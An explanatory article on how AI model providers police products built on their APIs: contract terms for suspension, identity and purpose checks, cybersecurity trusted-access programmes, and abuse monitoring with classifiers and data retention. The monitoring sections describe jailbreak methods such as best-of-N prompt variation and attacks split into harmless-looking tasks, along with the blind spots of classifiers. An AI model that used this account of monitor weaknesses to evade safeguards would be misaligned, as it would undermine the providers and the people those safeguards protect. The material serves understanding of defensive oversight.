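# Revoking API access: how AI model providers police the products built on their models

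## Providers, integrators and the right to cut off access

A provider revokes API access when it withdraws a customer's ability to use its AI model. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large models, run them on computers they control and sell access over the internet. An integrator is a business or developer that builds a product on a provider's model, such as a tutoring app or a customer-service chatbot. The integrator's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. The people who use the product are its end users. Most of them have no account with the provider, and many do not know which model produces the answers they read.

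Providers publish usage policies that govern what customers may do with their models, and they bind integrators to these policies by contract. An integrator that breaks the rules can lose access temporarily (suspension) or permanently (termination, or a ban). Either way, the parts of its product that depend on the model stop working until the integrator regains access or finds a substitute.

This sanction matters more because providers do little to vet ordinary products before release. OpenAI once required developers to register their applications, but it replaced that requirement with monitoring in November 2022, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Under the current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, a business needs approval to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not to build the models into an app.

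### The path of a request

A homework app, for example, might use a provider's model that the app's developer pays to access. When a pupil types a question about photosynthesis, the app sends it to the developer's server. Without showing the pupil, the server adds standing instructions on tone and subject (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps a page from a textbook. It attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the developer's account, and sends everything to the provider. The provider's software checks the key, screens the text, runs the model and charges the account for the amount of text processed. The answer goes back to the developer's server, which can filter or rewrite it before the pupil reads it.

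The developer knows the most about the pupil. It can require a login, ask for an age, read the whole conversation and close the pupil's account. It also writes the system prompt and decides what the app is for. The provider controls the model and its built-in filters, and it sees the traffic. For paying customers of Google's Gemini models, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) describe logs of prompts, responses, safety-filter triggers, the amount of text processed and IP addresses. According to its *Additional usage policies*, Google stores prompts and outputs for 55 days. The provider lacks context, however, because one API key may carry the messages of thousands of people, and an IP address may lead only to the developer's server. The traffic also doesn't show how the developer advertises the app or whether it checks anyone's age.

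Some integrators buy access to a model through another company's cloud platform. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, for example, both offer Anthropic's Claude models on machines that Amazon and Google run. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers on these platforms to follow the cloud company's policies as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic ordinarily can't see these customers' prompts or the model's answers, but for what it calls "Covered Models" it may keep and review both, even where it has otherwise agreed to store nothing. For other models, the cloud company is better placed than Anthropic to notice misuse.

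Until April 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's API on its platform. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a revised agreement between the two companies allowed OpenAI to sell its models through any cloud, and that Amazon expected to have them on Bedrock within weeks.

### Why hosting gives the provider a switch

The integrator never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The weights stay on the machines of the provider or the cloud company, and the integrator pays to use the model there. If the provider disables the key, the next request returns an error, and the integrator has no copy of the model to fall back on. The provider can do this without a court order or the integrator's cooperation, and without even knowing who the integrator is.

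A provider that publishes its model's weights gives up the ability to cut off access. Anyone can download the files, alter them and run them on their own hardware. Requests then don't pass through the provider, so it cannot read or refuse them. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but to enforce the licence it must learn of a breach, identify the person responsible and take legal action.

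OpenAI has the same problem on a smaller scale with software that customers install on their own systems. When the contract ends, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require the customer to "permanently delete the Licensed Materials and all copies thereof". OpenAI has to trust the customer to do this, even if it has just terminated that customer's contract. Little is at stake, because OpenAI licenses the software only for use with its hosted services, and it can still cut off the customer's access to those.

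### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to developers, to customers who come through cloud platforms and to the end users of products built on Claude. Anthropic only needs to suspect a breach before it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, found that the mention of warnings was added in a revision that took effect on 12 November 2026.

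OpenAI reserves a broader right to "withhold access where we reasonably believe it necessary" to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so it doesn't have to point to a broken rule. Customers can appeal. Google lists four measures for the Gemini API: an email to the developer, temporary usage limits, temporary suspension and, "as a last resort", closure of the account. Closure can extend to other Google services, and a company that keeps its email or files with Google would be hurt more by losing those than by losing a model.

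The commercial terms make the integrator responsible for what its end users do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to power their own products with Claude, and make each customer "responsible for all activity under its account". The customer must also cooperate when Anthropic asks for information to verify its identity or its use of the model. Under xAI's API agreement, selling access to an integrator creates no "direct contractual relationship" between xAI, which develops the Grok models, and the people who use the integrator's product.

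OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 likewise covers anyone who uses the models through a customer's application. OpenAI has since reissued the agreement, effective 1 January 2026 according to ConductAtlas (2026), so the details here are from the May 2025 version.

Anthropic's API customers must defend the company and pay any judgment if a third party sues it over an end user's prompts or over a use that broke the usage policy. OpenAI imposes a similar duty for claims that arise from a customer's application. Both companies cap most liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but neither applies the cap to this duty, so on paper even a two-person start-up could owe an unlimited amount over a careless feature.

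Anthropic can suspend a customer's access faster than it can usually terminate the contract. It may terminate for any reason on 30 days' notice, or for a material breach that the customer has not cured within 30 days of being notified. It may terminate immediately only if it believes that the law forbids it to serve the customer. But it may suspend "any portion or all of the Services" without waiting if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any one of its end users, is breaking the usage policy. It promises "reasonable efforts" to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has cured the problem, "where curable", and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses in the meantime. So although the usage policy lists termination among the possible responses to a mere suspicion, a provider that wants to act quickly will suspend first, and the suspension is effectively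 a ban if the customer has no prospect of curing the problem.

OpenAI also allowed 30 days to fix a material breach before termination. As an intermediate step, it could ask a customer to suspend the account of an end user who broke the rules, and could suspend the account itself if the customer was slow to act. Direct suspension suits accounts that OpenAI administers, such as an employee's seat in a company workspace, but a person who uses an integrator's app often has an account only with the integrator. If the integrator will not act, OpenAI may have to limit or suspend the integrator's access. OpenAI promised to try to give warning first, but it could act "without prior notice to the extent reasonably necessary".

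The contract that this agreement replaced, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, gave integrators somewhat better protection. It let OpenAI suspend customers for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, and OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to let them fix the problem first. By May 2025, OpenAI could suspend a customer for any violation and no longer promised a chance to fix it beforehand.

### Other levers

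Most misuse does not lead to a closed account. Providers run automatic filters that refuse a single request or stop an answer partway but leave the account open. Anthropic says such a request-level block "does not by itself indicate a violation"; a nurse asking about overdoses can trigger a filter as easily as someone who intends harm. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may send in a given period, slow a product down without shutting it off. A provider can also withdraw a single capability. Anthropic runs programmes that give only approved customers access to certain models or features, and it can remove a customer from a programme without closing the account.

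Outside its own systems, a provider depends on other people's decisions. It can sue, although Anthropic and OpenAI both send ordinary disputes to private arbitration. Anthropic keeps the right to seek equitable relief, which includes court orders to stop an activity. OpenAI's older terms explicitly gave the purpose as stopping "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services".

A provider can also go to the authorities. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to them, and OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. After a suspension or termination, OpenAI may share information about a customer's abusive content when reasonably necessary to protect others. A provider can also complain to the app store that distributes the integrator's product, but the store applies its own rules and may decline to act.

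Revocation is the strongest measure a provider can take alone. It stops everything the account does, including misuse that no filter would have detected, and the provider's terms protect the provider from claims for damage caused by the cutoff. A lawsuit can win compensation and the police can make arrests, but both may take months.

Suspending API access takes the product away from every end user, nearly all of whom may have done nothing wrong, whereas blocking a single request withholds one answer from one person. Providers are therefore reluctant to suspend access and tend to start with milder measures. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension", and restrictions or deactivation may follow if the violations continue.

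### Three kinds of violator

The effect of a cut-off depends heavily on who loses access. Some violators are careless integrators, real businesses that have misread a rule or never read it. The developer of the homework app would be one if it had chosen Gemini, because Google bars products aimed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them. The app could comply if it were built on Claude, since Anthropic permits products for minors that meet additional guidelines. A better-known example of a careless integrator is the toy-maker FoloToy, which OpenAI suspended in November 2025.

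Carelessness by an integrator can be hard to spot in API traffic. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review certain medical and legal recommendations before they reach anyone who might rely on them, but the provider can rarely tell from a prompt that there is no reviewer. Once it finds out, it has considerable leverage, because the integrator has a name and paying customers to protect and so has good reason to fix the product quickly.

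Other integrators follow the rules but have end users who do not. A writing assistant might serve fifty thousand people, a dozen of whom use it to draft phishing emails, messages that trick the recipient into giving up a password. Their requests reach the provider under the integrator's key, mixed in with everyone else's, and the contract makes the integrator responsible whether or not it knew. Closing the account would stop the dozen but also cut off all the other users. The integrator can respond far more precisely because it can see which login sent which message. This is a good reason for the provider to ask it to act first, provided it is willing and has kept the records.

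The third kind of violator is an operation that signs up in order to break the rules, whether to run a fraud, spread covert propaganda or resell access to people the provider has barred. It gives false details and treats accounts as disposable. Anthropic forbids the usual methods, including opening multiple accounts to avoid detection, paying with stolen cards and returning after a ban under another account. But such an operator never intended to keep the terms it accepted. A duty to pay Anthropic's legal costs means little when the customer's name is false. Advance notice only gives the operator time to move its work elsewhere, so the power to suspend without notice matters most here. Even then, an operation that loses one account may have to do little more than open another.

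When a provider first sees signs of misuse, it may not know who is responsible. A burst of phishing text under a single API key could come from the account holder, from one customer of an honest app, or from someone using a developer's unguarded demonstration page. Because the traffic alone may not show which, the provider has a reason to find out who its customers are before it sells to them.

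## Checking who a customer is before granting access

In March 2026, anyone with an email address and a credit card could get developer access to most of the leading AI models. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, had opened developer accounts with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic to see what each company would ask. It signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Landymore reported in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that four of the five companies asked "no substantive vetting questions", despite the word "toy" in the name. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

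PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms. Each bear took less than 15 minutes.

OpenAI told PIRG that every developer must follow its rules on protecting minors, that it acts against those it finds breaking them, and that it runs classifiers (programs that sort text automatically) to help prevent harm to minors. These measures all apply after a developer has signed up. OpenAI had earlier said that the toy-makers using its models were responsible for keeping children safe. It also told PIRG that FoloToy, the toy-maker it suspended in 2025, still had no access, although FoloToy was advertising toys as running on GPT-5.1. Landymore suggested that the advertising might be false, or that FoloToy might have opened a new account under another name or be using one of the models whose weights OpenAI gives away.

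The test covers only the first few minutes of a customer's relationship with a provider. PIRG's bears never went on sale, so OpenAI and the others had little chance to notice them from API traffic. A toy for children would not necessarily break the rules either, since OpenAI lets several toy-makers use its models. Google is harder to defend, because PIRG found at least five AI toys online that were described as running on Gemini, despite Google's ban on products for minors.

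R.J. Cross, who wrote the report with Rory Erlich, objected most to the companies treating developers differently from their own users. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18, yet a developer can put the same models in a product for small children. Cross said that if she were in the companies' place, she would at least want a list of everyone who planned to make something for kids. A provider can't compile that list unless it asks developers at sign-up. Developers often don't have to disclose that they are building for children, according to WISPIRG's *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026), a campaign email from a PIRG group.

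PIRG tested seven chatbot toys later in the year, and two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous household items. In Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), Cross still complained that AI companies left safety to "unvetted third parties". The toys' failures are only indirect evidence about vetting, since a company could answer every question at sign-up and still build a bad filter.

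### Passports, selfies and company registers

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a status called Verified Organization, which customers would need to use certain future models through its API. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that applicants needed a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and that some organisations would not be eligible. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

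OpenAI has since tightened that limit. Under its current *API Organization Verification* rules, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access if they try to verify more. Verification starts with a prompt in the customer's account, and OpenAI may ask for a business check, an identity check or both.

For the business check, the customer provides its legal name and address, accurate information about its activities or its intended use of OpenAI, and official company documents. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. It can check the answers against official registers and screen the company for legal and other risks.

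OpenAI's identity check requires a person to photograph an original passport, driving licence or similar card and, if asked, take a selfie. OpenAI rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, all of which are easier to fake than a physical card.

A customer that fails verification keeps whatever access it already had, so verification protects particular models and features rather than the whole API. The maker of a talking toy bear may never be asked to verify its identity, because the toy doesn't need the newest model.

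Anthropic began a similar scheme in 2026 for what it calls "a few use cases". According to *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask customers to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or during routine checks on existing accounts. Individuals need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects the documents.

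These checks can establish that a company exists and that a real person applied on its behalf, but they are less likely to reveal who controls it. Banks normally ask corporate customers to name their main owners, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes owners in its published list of what applicants need.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Providers ask far more of customers who want help with hacking. A company testing its own defences may need a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, but an attacker wants the same thing. Providers often can't tell the two apart from the text of the request, so OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes, which relax the model's refusals for customers whose identity and work they have reviewed.

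OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and it makes some general-purpose models less likely to refuse. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, in which a company authorises specialists to attack its systems, and gives access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. A stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. OpenAI offers Red only to organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals.

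Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before the identity check, they must secure their account with a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at sign-in. They can then no longer sign in with passwords or codes sent by text message. Members who had joined under looser rules had until 1 October 2026 to meet the stricter ones. Organisations describe their security expertise, the defensive work they plan to do and the account they expect to use.

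Neither passing the identity check nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that approval covers only the named people, projects and models. A company approved for Blue must apply again for Red. Even after approval, the relaxed refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects.

The three tiers of Anthropic's programme are Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their security work and attest to the security controls their tier requires. Anthropic aims to give a first response within seven business days, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review every organisation in depth, though members of an earlier programme, Project Glasswing, don't need new approval for current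 models.

Anthropic says it may turn away applicants even if they pass an ID check. It considers whether an organisation's main business is defence against attacks, whether someone might divert the capability to other uses, and whether local law could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. This data can provide evidence that a customer is doing different work from what it described.

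Integrators can't freely pass these capabilities on. OpenAI bars approved customers from reselling Daybreak or building it into products for their own customers, and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the approved company's own staff run the model and the client receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. Each service needs its own application and a company officer's approval. As of its October 2026 rules, Anthropic had not begun reviewing applications for products that clients operate themselves. This caution makes sense because letting an integrator give access to thousands of unvetted users would defeat most of the purpose of vetting it.

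Anthropic can review some customers that would otherwise be hidden behind an integrator's account. If a coding tool built on Claude supports the programme, an organisation using the tool can ask the integrator for an enrolment link and apply to Anthropic directly. The same approach could in principle work for other risky uses, but it suits businesses much better than children using AI toys.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power and for models

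Banks have long had to establish who their customers are and what they want an account for, a requirement called know-your-customer (KYC). AI policy proposals have borrowed the term both for companies that rent out computing power, which customers can use to train or run their own models, and for companies that sell access to a finished model.

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. These requirements would apply only above a threshold, chosen to cover just the developers of the most advanced models and adjusted by the government over time. Egan and Heim saw an advantage in this approach over controls on chip sales, because a company that rents out chips can suspend a customer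 at any time.

The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the ultimate owners of customer companies. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rested on an older order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

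Since 19 November 2026, a more recent US rule has required export licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule concerns the supply of chips and computing power, and barely covers who may send questions to a chatbot. But it gives operators a strong reason to check who their large customers are, because anyone deciding whether a data centre needs a licence has to know this.

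Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) dealt more directly with the sale of model access. It proposed that, for sensitive uses of highly capable models, whichever company deals directly with the customer should know who that customer is. This could be the model's developer, the maker of an application or the cloud company that runs it. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have to know the integrator that holds an account with it, and the integrator would have to know its own users. If the integrator sold through another company, that company would have to know the users instead.

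Rules for computing power would do little about API misuse. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so a threshold can identify the few customers who do it. But a fraud gang may need only a few thousand short messages, and it never has to rent a chip itself. A cloud company following Egan and Heim's scheme would check OpenAI or Anthropic but would have no reason to check PIRG AI Toy Inc.

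A duty to check customers before granting model access would need some other trigger, such as the capability a customer wants or the people its product serves. The cybersecurity programmes already use capability as a trigger. A trigger based on the people served would cover toy-makers, many of which need only a cheap and otherwise harmless model.

### Objections to stricter checks

Small developers bear much of the harm when verification goes wrong. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer had verified a personal account and then could not verify the business account where they needed the new models. A reply suggested using a different ID or waiting 90 days. In *Unable to reset the verification link*, another developer had spent more than a month trying to restart a failed check and was paying unexpected charges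 after switching to a personal account.

Two complaints aren't enough to tell how often this happens. But OpenAI's later limit of one account or organisation per person makes the first problem worse, because its instructions no longer say that the same ID will work again after a waiting period. OpenAI also says that nobody can manually override a result, and it won't give further details of a decision. The limit is harder on a freelancer with two businesses than on a company with thirty employees, which can ask someone else to verify. Analysts at the consultancy Forrester expected this effect, and their *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* listed tying each developer to a single client organisation among the likely reasons for the policy.

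The usual answer is to reserve heavier checks for riskier capabilities. Both companies do roughly this, and they let unsuccessful applicants keep their existing access, which makes rejection less harmful. But this approach leaves the toy-maker unchecked. A lighter remedy for that case would be to ask one or two questions at sign-up about the product and its intended age group, which a freelancer would only have to answer truthfully.

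Identity checks also raise privacy concerns. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some Claude users feared a company would store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on verification data and that Persona holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's platform when they need to, for instance to review an appeal. These limits help, but Persona's collection of passports and selfies is still attractive to thieves, and people can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password. Checking companies instead of people would reduce the risk. OpenAI already requires only business verification for advertisers.

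Checks can also exclude people by country. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries and territories on its list, while Anthropic accepts them from "most countries". Forrester, a consultancy, guessed that OpenAI also wanted to block developers from hostile countries. Biometric Update noted that OpenAI introduced the 2025 scheme after announcing that it would remove certain accounts of users from China and North Korea.

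Anthropic's reason for considering an applicant's legal environment is fairly strong when the model can write working exploits, because even an honest security firm may be unable to refuse its own government's demand for access. The reason is much weaker for a model that drafts marketing copy. Even for hacking tools, excluding a country leaves its hospitals and banks with weaker help against the same attackers that others face. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty, because a passport doesn't show who pays its holder.

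The last common objection is that serious criminals will get through anyway. Requiring a physical card and a live selfie makes forgery harder, but an operator can avoid forgery by paying someone to use a genuine passport. OpenAI accepts this point in *Request Daybreak Access*, where it writes that the extra identity and use-case checks in its cybersecurity programme "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and describes them as working together with other safeguards.

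If a provider doesn't check identity, an operator who loses an account can open another with just a new email address and a way to pay. An identity check forces the operator to find another person willing to be verified, who may reveal the arrangement or ask for more money. This makes opening accounts in bulk slower and more expensive, even though no single check is hard to beat.

### Three customers at the door

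How much a check achieves depends on what the provider tries to find out. Suppose a provider ran three checks on every new API customer. In an identity check, it would confirm that the company and its representative were real. In an ownership check, it would ask who controls the company and search for other accounts with the same owner. In a purpose check, it would ask what the customer was building and for whom, and compare the answer with the company's public statements. The table gives the likely results for a careless toy-maker, a network of shell organisations (companies that exist mainly on paper) and a thief using an honest customer's API key.

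| | Identity check | Ownership check | Purpose check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless toy-maker | Passes | Passes | Caught, if the provider looks at the product |
| Shell organisations | Pass, but need a real person for each | Caught, if the true owner appears in the records | Pass with a believable story |
| Thief with a stolen key | Never takes it | Never takes it | Never takes it |

The toy-maker is a real business with a real director and nothing to hide about its owners. Only the third check addresses the problem. If the company says it is making a bear for four-year-olds, Google can refuse at once. OpenAI, which allows such products, could ask how the bear handles questions about sex or matches, and put the company on the kind of list Cross wanted.

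But a tick-box may not be enough. In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to suspend sales of these toys. The group found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, Daily Voice reported, and many of the listings promoted toys for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. A seller who does that might well tell a provider that its product is for adults. The provider's staff would quickly see the mismatch if they opened the shop page.

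Shops can make this check more easily than providers, because they have the packaging, the advertising and the toy itself. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, reported on 3 December that Amazon was removing many AI toys and bringing in safety checks as strict as those it might apply to life jackets. However, a shop can check a product only after the manufacturer has built it and perhaps sold it elsewhere. Shops also cannot check software that is not distributed through them.

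If the operator of a shell network wanted ten verified organisations, OpenAI's original rule would have let one person use the same passport to verify the first immediately and another every 90 days, reaching the tenth after 810 days, or a little over two years. Under the present rule the operator needs ten people, which is a real obstacle for a small fraud but adds only modestly to the costs of a large one.

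An ownership check could expose all ten companies if the same person owned them. Criminals may avoid this by registering each company to a nominee, someone who lends their name for a fee. The check then depends on how well the country of registration keeps its records. A purpose check adds little, because anyone can plausibly claim to be building a "customer-service assistant for a small retailer". Ten companies with the same story, address and payment card would look odd, but a reviewer would notice only by comparing the applications.

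Someone who steals a customer's API key avoids these checks, because the customer has already passed them. Stricter vetting can even make a stolen key more valuable, since a key belonging to an approved security firm may unlock help that an ordinary key does not.

Providers have to make stolen credentials harder to use. Anthropic is phasing out API keys for members of its Defense tier, who have until 15 December 2026 to switch to other ways of connecting. Until then, their keys expire every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to list the IP addresses they will send requests from, and requests from any other address return an error.

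Ordinary API customers don't have to meet these requirements. An address list also doesn't stop a thief who has broken into the customer's own server, because the requests then come from an approved address with a valid credential. The provider would have to detect the thief from the content of the requests or from a change in how the account is used.

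## Detecting violations in a customer's API traffic

After sign-up, a provider learns about a customer mainly from the requests made with the customer's API key. There are far too many for staff to read, so providers use abuse monitoring, which combines automated and human checks to pick out a small number of accounts for closer attention. Software classifies each prompt and answer, counts each account's flags over time and looks for patterns. Another AI model or a person reviews the worst cases, and the provider then decides how to respond.

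Microsoft describes a four-stage process for detecting and handling violations on Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models on its cloud. The stages are content classification, abuse pattern capture, review and decision, and notification and action.

### Microsoft's four stages

The service classifies content while it handles a request. Microsoft's classifiers scan the prompt and the model's output, including images, for several categories of harm and assign a severity level to what they find. The classifiers may themselves be language models. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations, several of which can run on the same conversation at once. That report covers Anthropic's own chat service, Claude.ai, and the set of classifiers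 run on API traffic may not be exactly the same.

A single flag is weak evidence that a customer has broken the rules, since legitimate work can trigger a filter. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives the example of police analysts reviewing threats.

In the next stage, abuse pattern capture, Microsoft's algorithms combine the flags into a score for the customer. The score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is getting worse and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, raise the score because they are rarely accidental.

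Ranking accounts by their number of flags would penalise popular products. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. A homework app that sends two million requests a day would collect about 2,000 flags even if no pupil misbehaved. A fraud gang that sends 500 requests, all of them harmful, would collect at most 500. Ranking accounts by the share of requests flagged would put the gang first, but it could miss a few phishers among a writing assistant's many honest users.

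To find those few, the provider needs to tell the integrator's end users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that integrators attach a safety identifier, a scrambled code for each end user. In 2024, Microsoft introduced a report that shows integrators which of their end users appear abusive. The report depends on user information that integrators choose to send with their requests.

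Microsoft then reviews a sample of the suspicious prompts and outputs. By default, an AI model does this, and the monitoring system does not store the text it checks. Microsoft added this AI review to its published description in November 2024. A person may review the text if the model's confidence is too low in a complicated case, or if the automated system is unavailable. Only authorised employees can do this human review, and they need a manager's approval for access, use secured workstations and look up individual requests by their ID numbers. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, these reviewers are also located there.

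Using a model for the second check saves staff time and keeps people from reading private text. But the second model may repeat the classifier's mistake if both lack the same context. A human reviewer looking at the same sample may also make that mistake, but can ask the customer about it.

If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. Amazon may also email Bedrock customers, using the address on the account, to ask how they are using the service, and it can suspend those that don't reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. An integrator whose account still lists a former employee's address could lose access without seeing the email.

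### What providers scan and how long they keep it

The other large providers also combine automated scanning with further review, but they publish less about how they score accounts. At Google, staff may manually review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity, to confirm or correct the automated result.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

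Anthropic's published rules are most specific for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* defines covered models as those that are a substantial step up in capability and would create elevated risk if misused, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic normally deletes prompts and outputs for these models after 30 days. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 as the first generally available covered model, that the company would keep flagged material for up to two years.

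How much customer traffic Amazon keeps depends on which model the customer chooses. For most of the OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. It keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses.

| Provider and service | What it scans | Who reviews suspicious traffic | How long it keeps prompts and outputs |
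|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Prompts and outputs, including images | An AI model by default, then authorised staff if needed | Nothing from AI review; its data guide gives no period for text stored for human review |
| Google, Gemini API | API use, with prompts, added context and outputs logged | Authorised staff | 55 days |
| OpenAI, API | Prompts and outputs, plus images and files for child sexual abuse material | Automated systems and staff, unless the customer has an exemption | Up to 30 days by default |
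| Anthropic, Covered Models | Prompts and outputs | Automated systems, then a small group of approved staff | 30 days by default, longer if flagged |
| AWS, Bedrock | Varies by model | Automated systems; AWS staff may review flagged Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic | From nothing to 30 days, depending on the model |

These retention periods matter when a provider learns of misuse from someone else. If a victim reports a fraudulent message 40 days after a customer generated it, Google should still have the prompt. OpenAI would normally have deleted it ten days earlier. Longer retention gives investigators more evidence, but it also exposes more private text to theft and court orders.

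### Finding patterns across many requests

Some misuse is spread across requests that each look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student, but together they may suggest preparation for an attack.

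Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. A classifier that discards each request after checking it can't detect the repetition. The company also wants to detect espionage and data-extortion campaigns, in which attackers may split the work into many separate tasks.

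A provider can look for these patterns without having staff read every conversation. The least intrusive method is to keep the classifiers' scores and discard the text. An April 2026 version of AWS's Bedrock guide described using classifier metrics to find recurring behaviour, without storing prompts or outputs. AWS could also share combined, anonymised metrics with the companies that made the models.

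Scores could show, for example, that an account's share of flagged requests had jumped from 0.1% to 5% overnight, perhaps because someone had stolen its key. They would not help with Houze's example if the classifier rated both questions harmless. To connect the two questions, the provider's software has to compare their text.

Anthropic therefore began requiring customers of its Covered Models to let it, or their cloud provider, retain the text. Its software analyses the stored requests together. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them, but approved reviewers can open what the software flags, and a log they cannot alter records each access. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the policy to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success".

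Many customers did object. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep its traffic in its own cloud storage, with its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as efforts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. The flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

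OpenAI's Private Safety Processing lets customers keep the text on infrastructure they control, or encrypt it with their own keys on OpenAI's infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that wants to contest the result can show OpenAI the underlying text.

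Sending flags to the customer makes sense when a criminal has stolen a bank's key, because the bank also wants to stop the misuse and knows what its employees normally do. It is much less useful if the customer is breaking the rules. This is less likely because the arrangements are mainly for established businesses, but even those can have a rogue department or a careless product team. OpenAI's version gives OpenAI more information in such a case, but a label such as "cyberattack, high severity" doesn't show whether the customer is attacking someone or testing its own defences. If the customer refuses to share the text, OpenAI may have to decide without it.

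### Exempt customers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms may need this because of duties to patients or clients. The provider can still run classifiers while it handles each request, but it normally can't look for patterns later. Private Safety Processing is OpenAI's attempt to remove that limitation.

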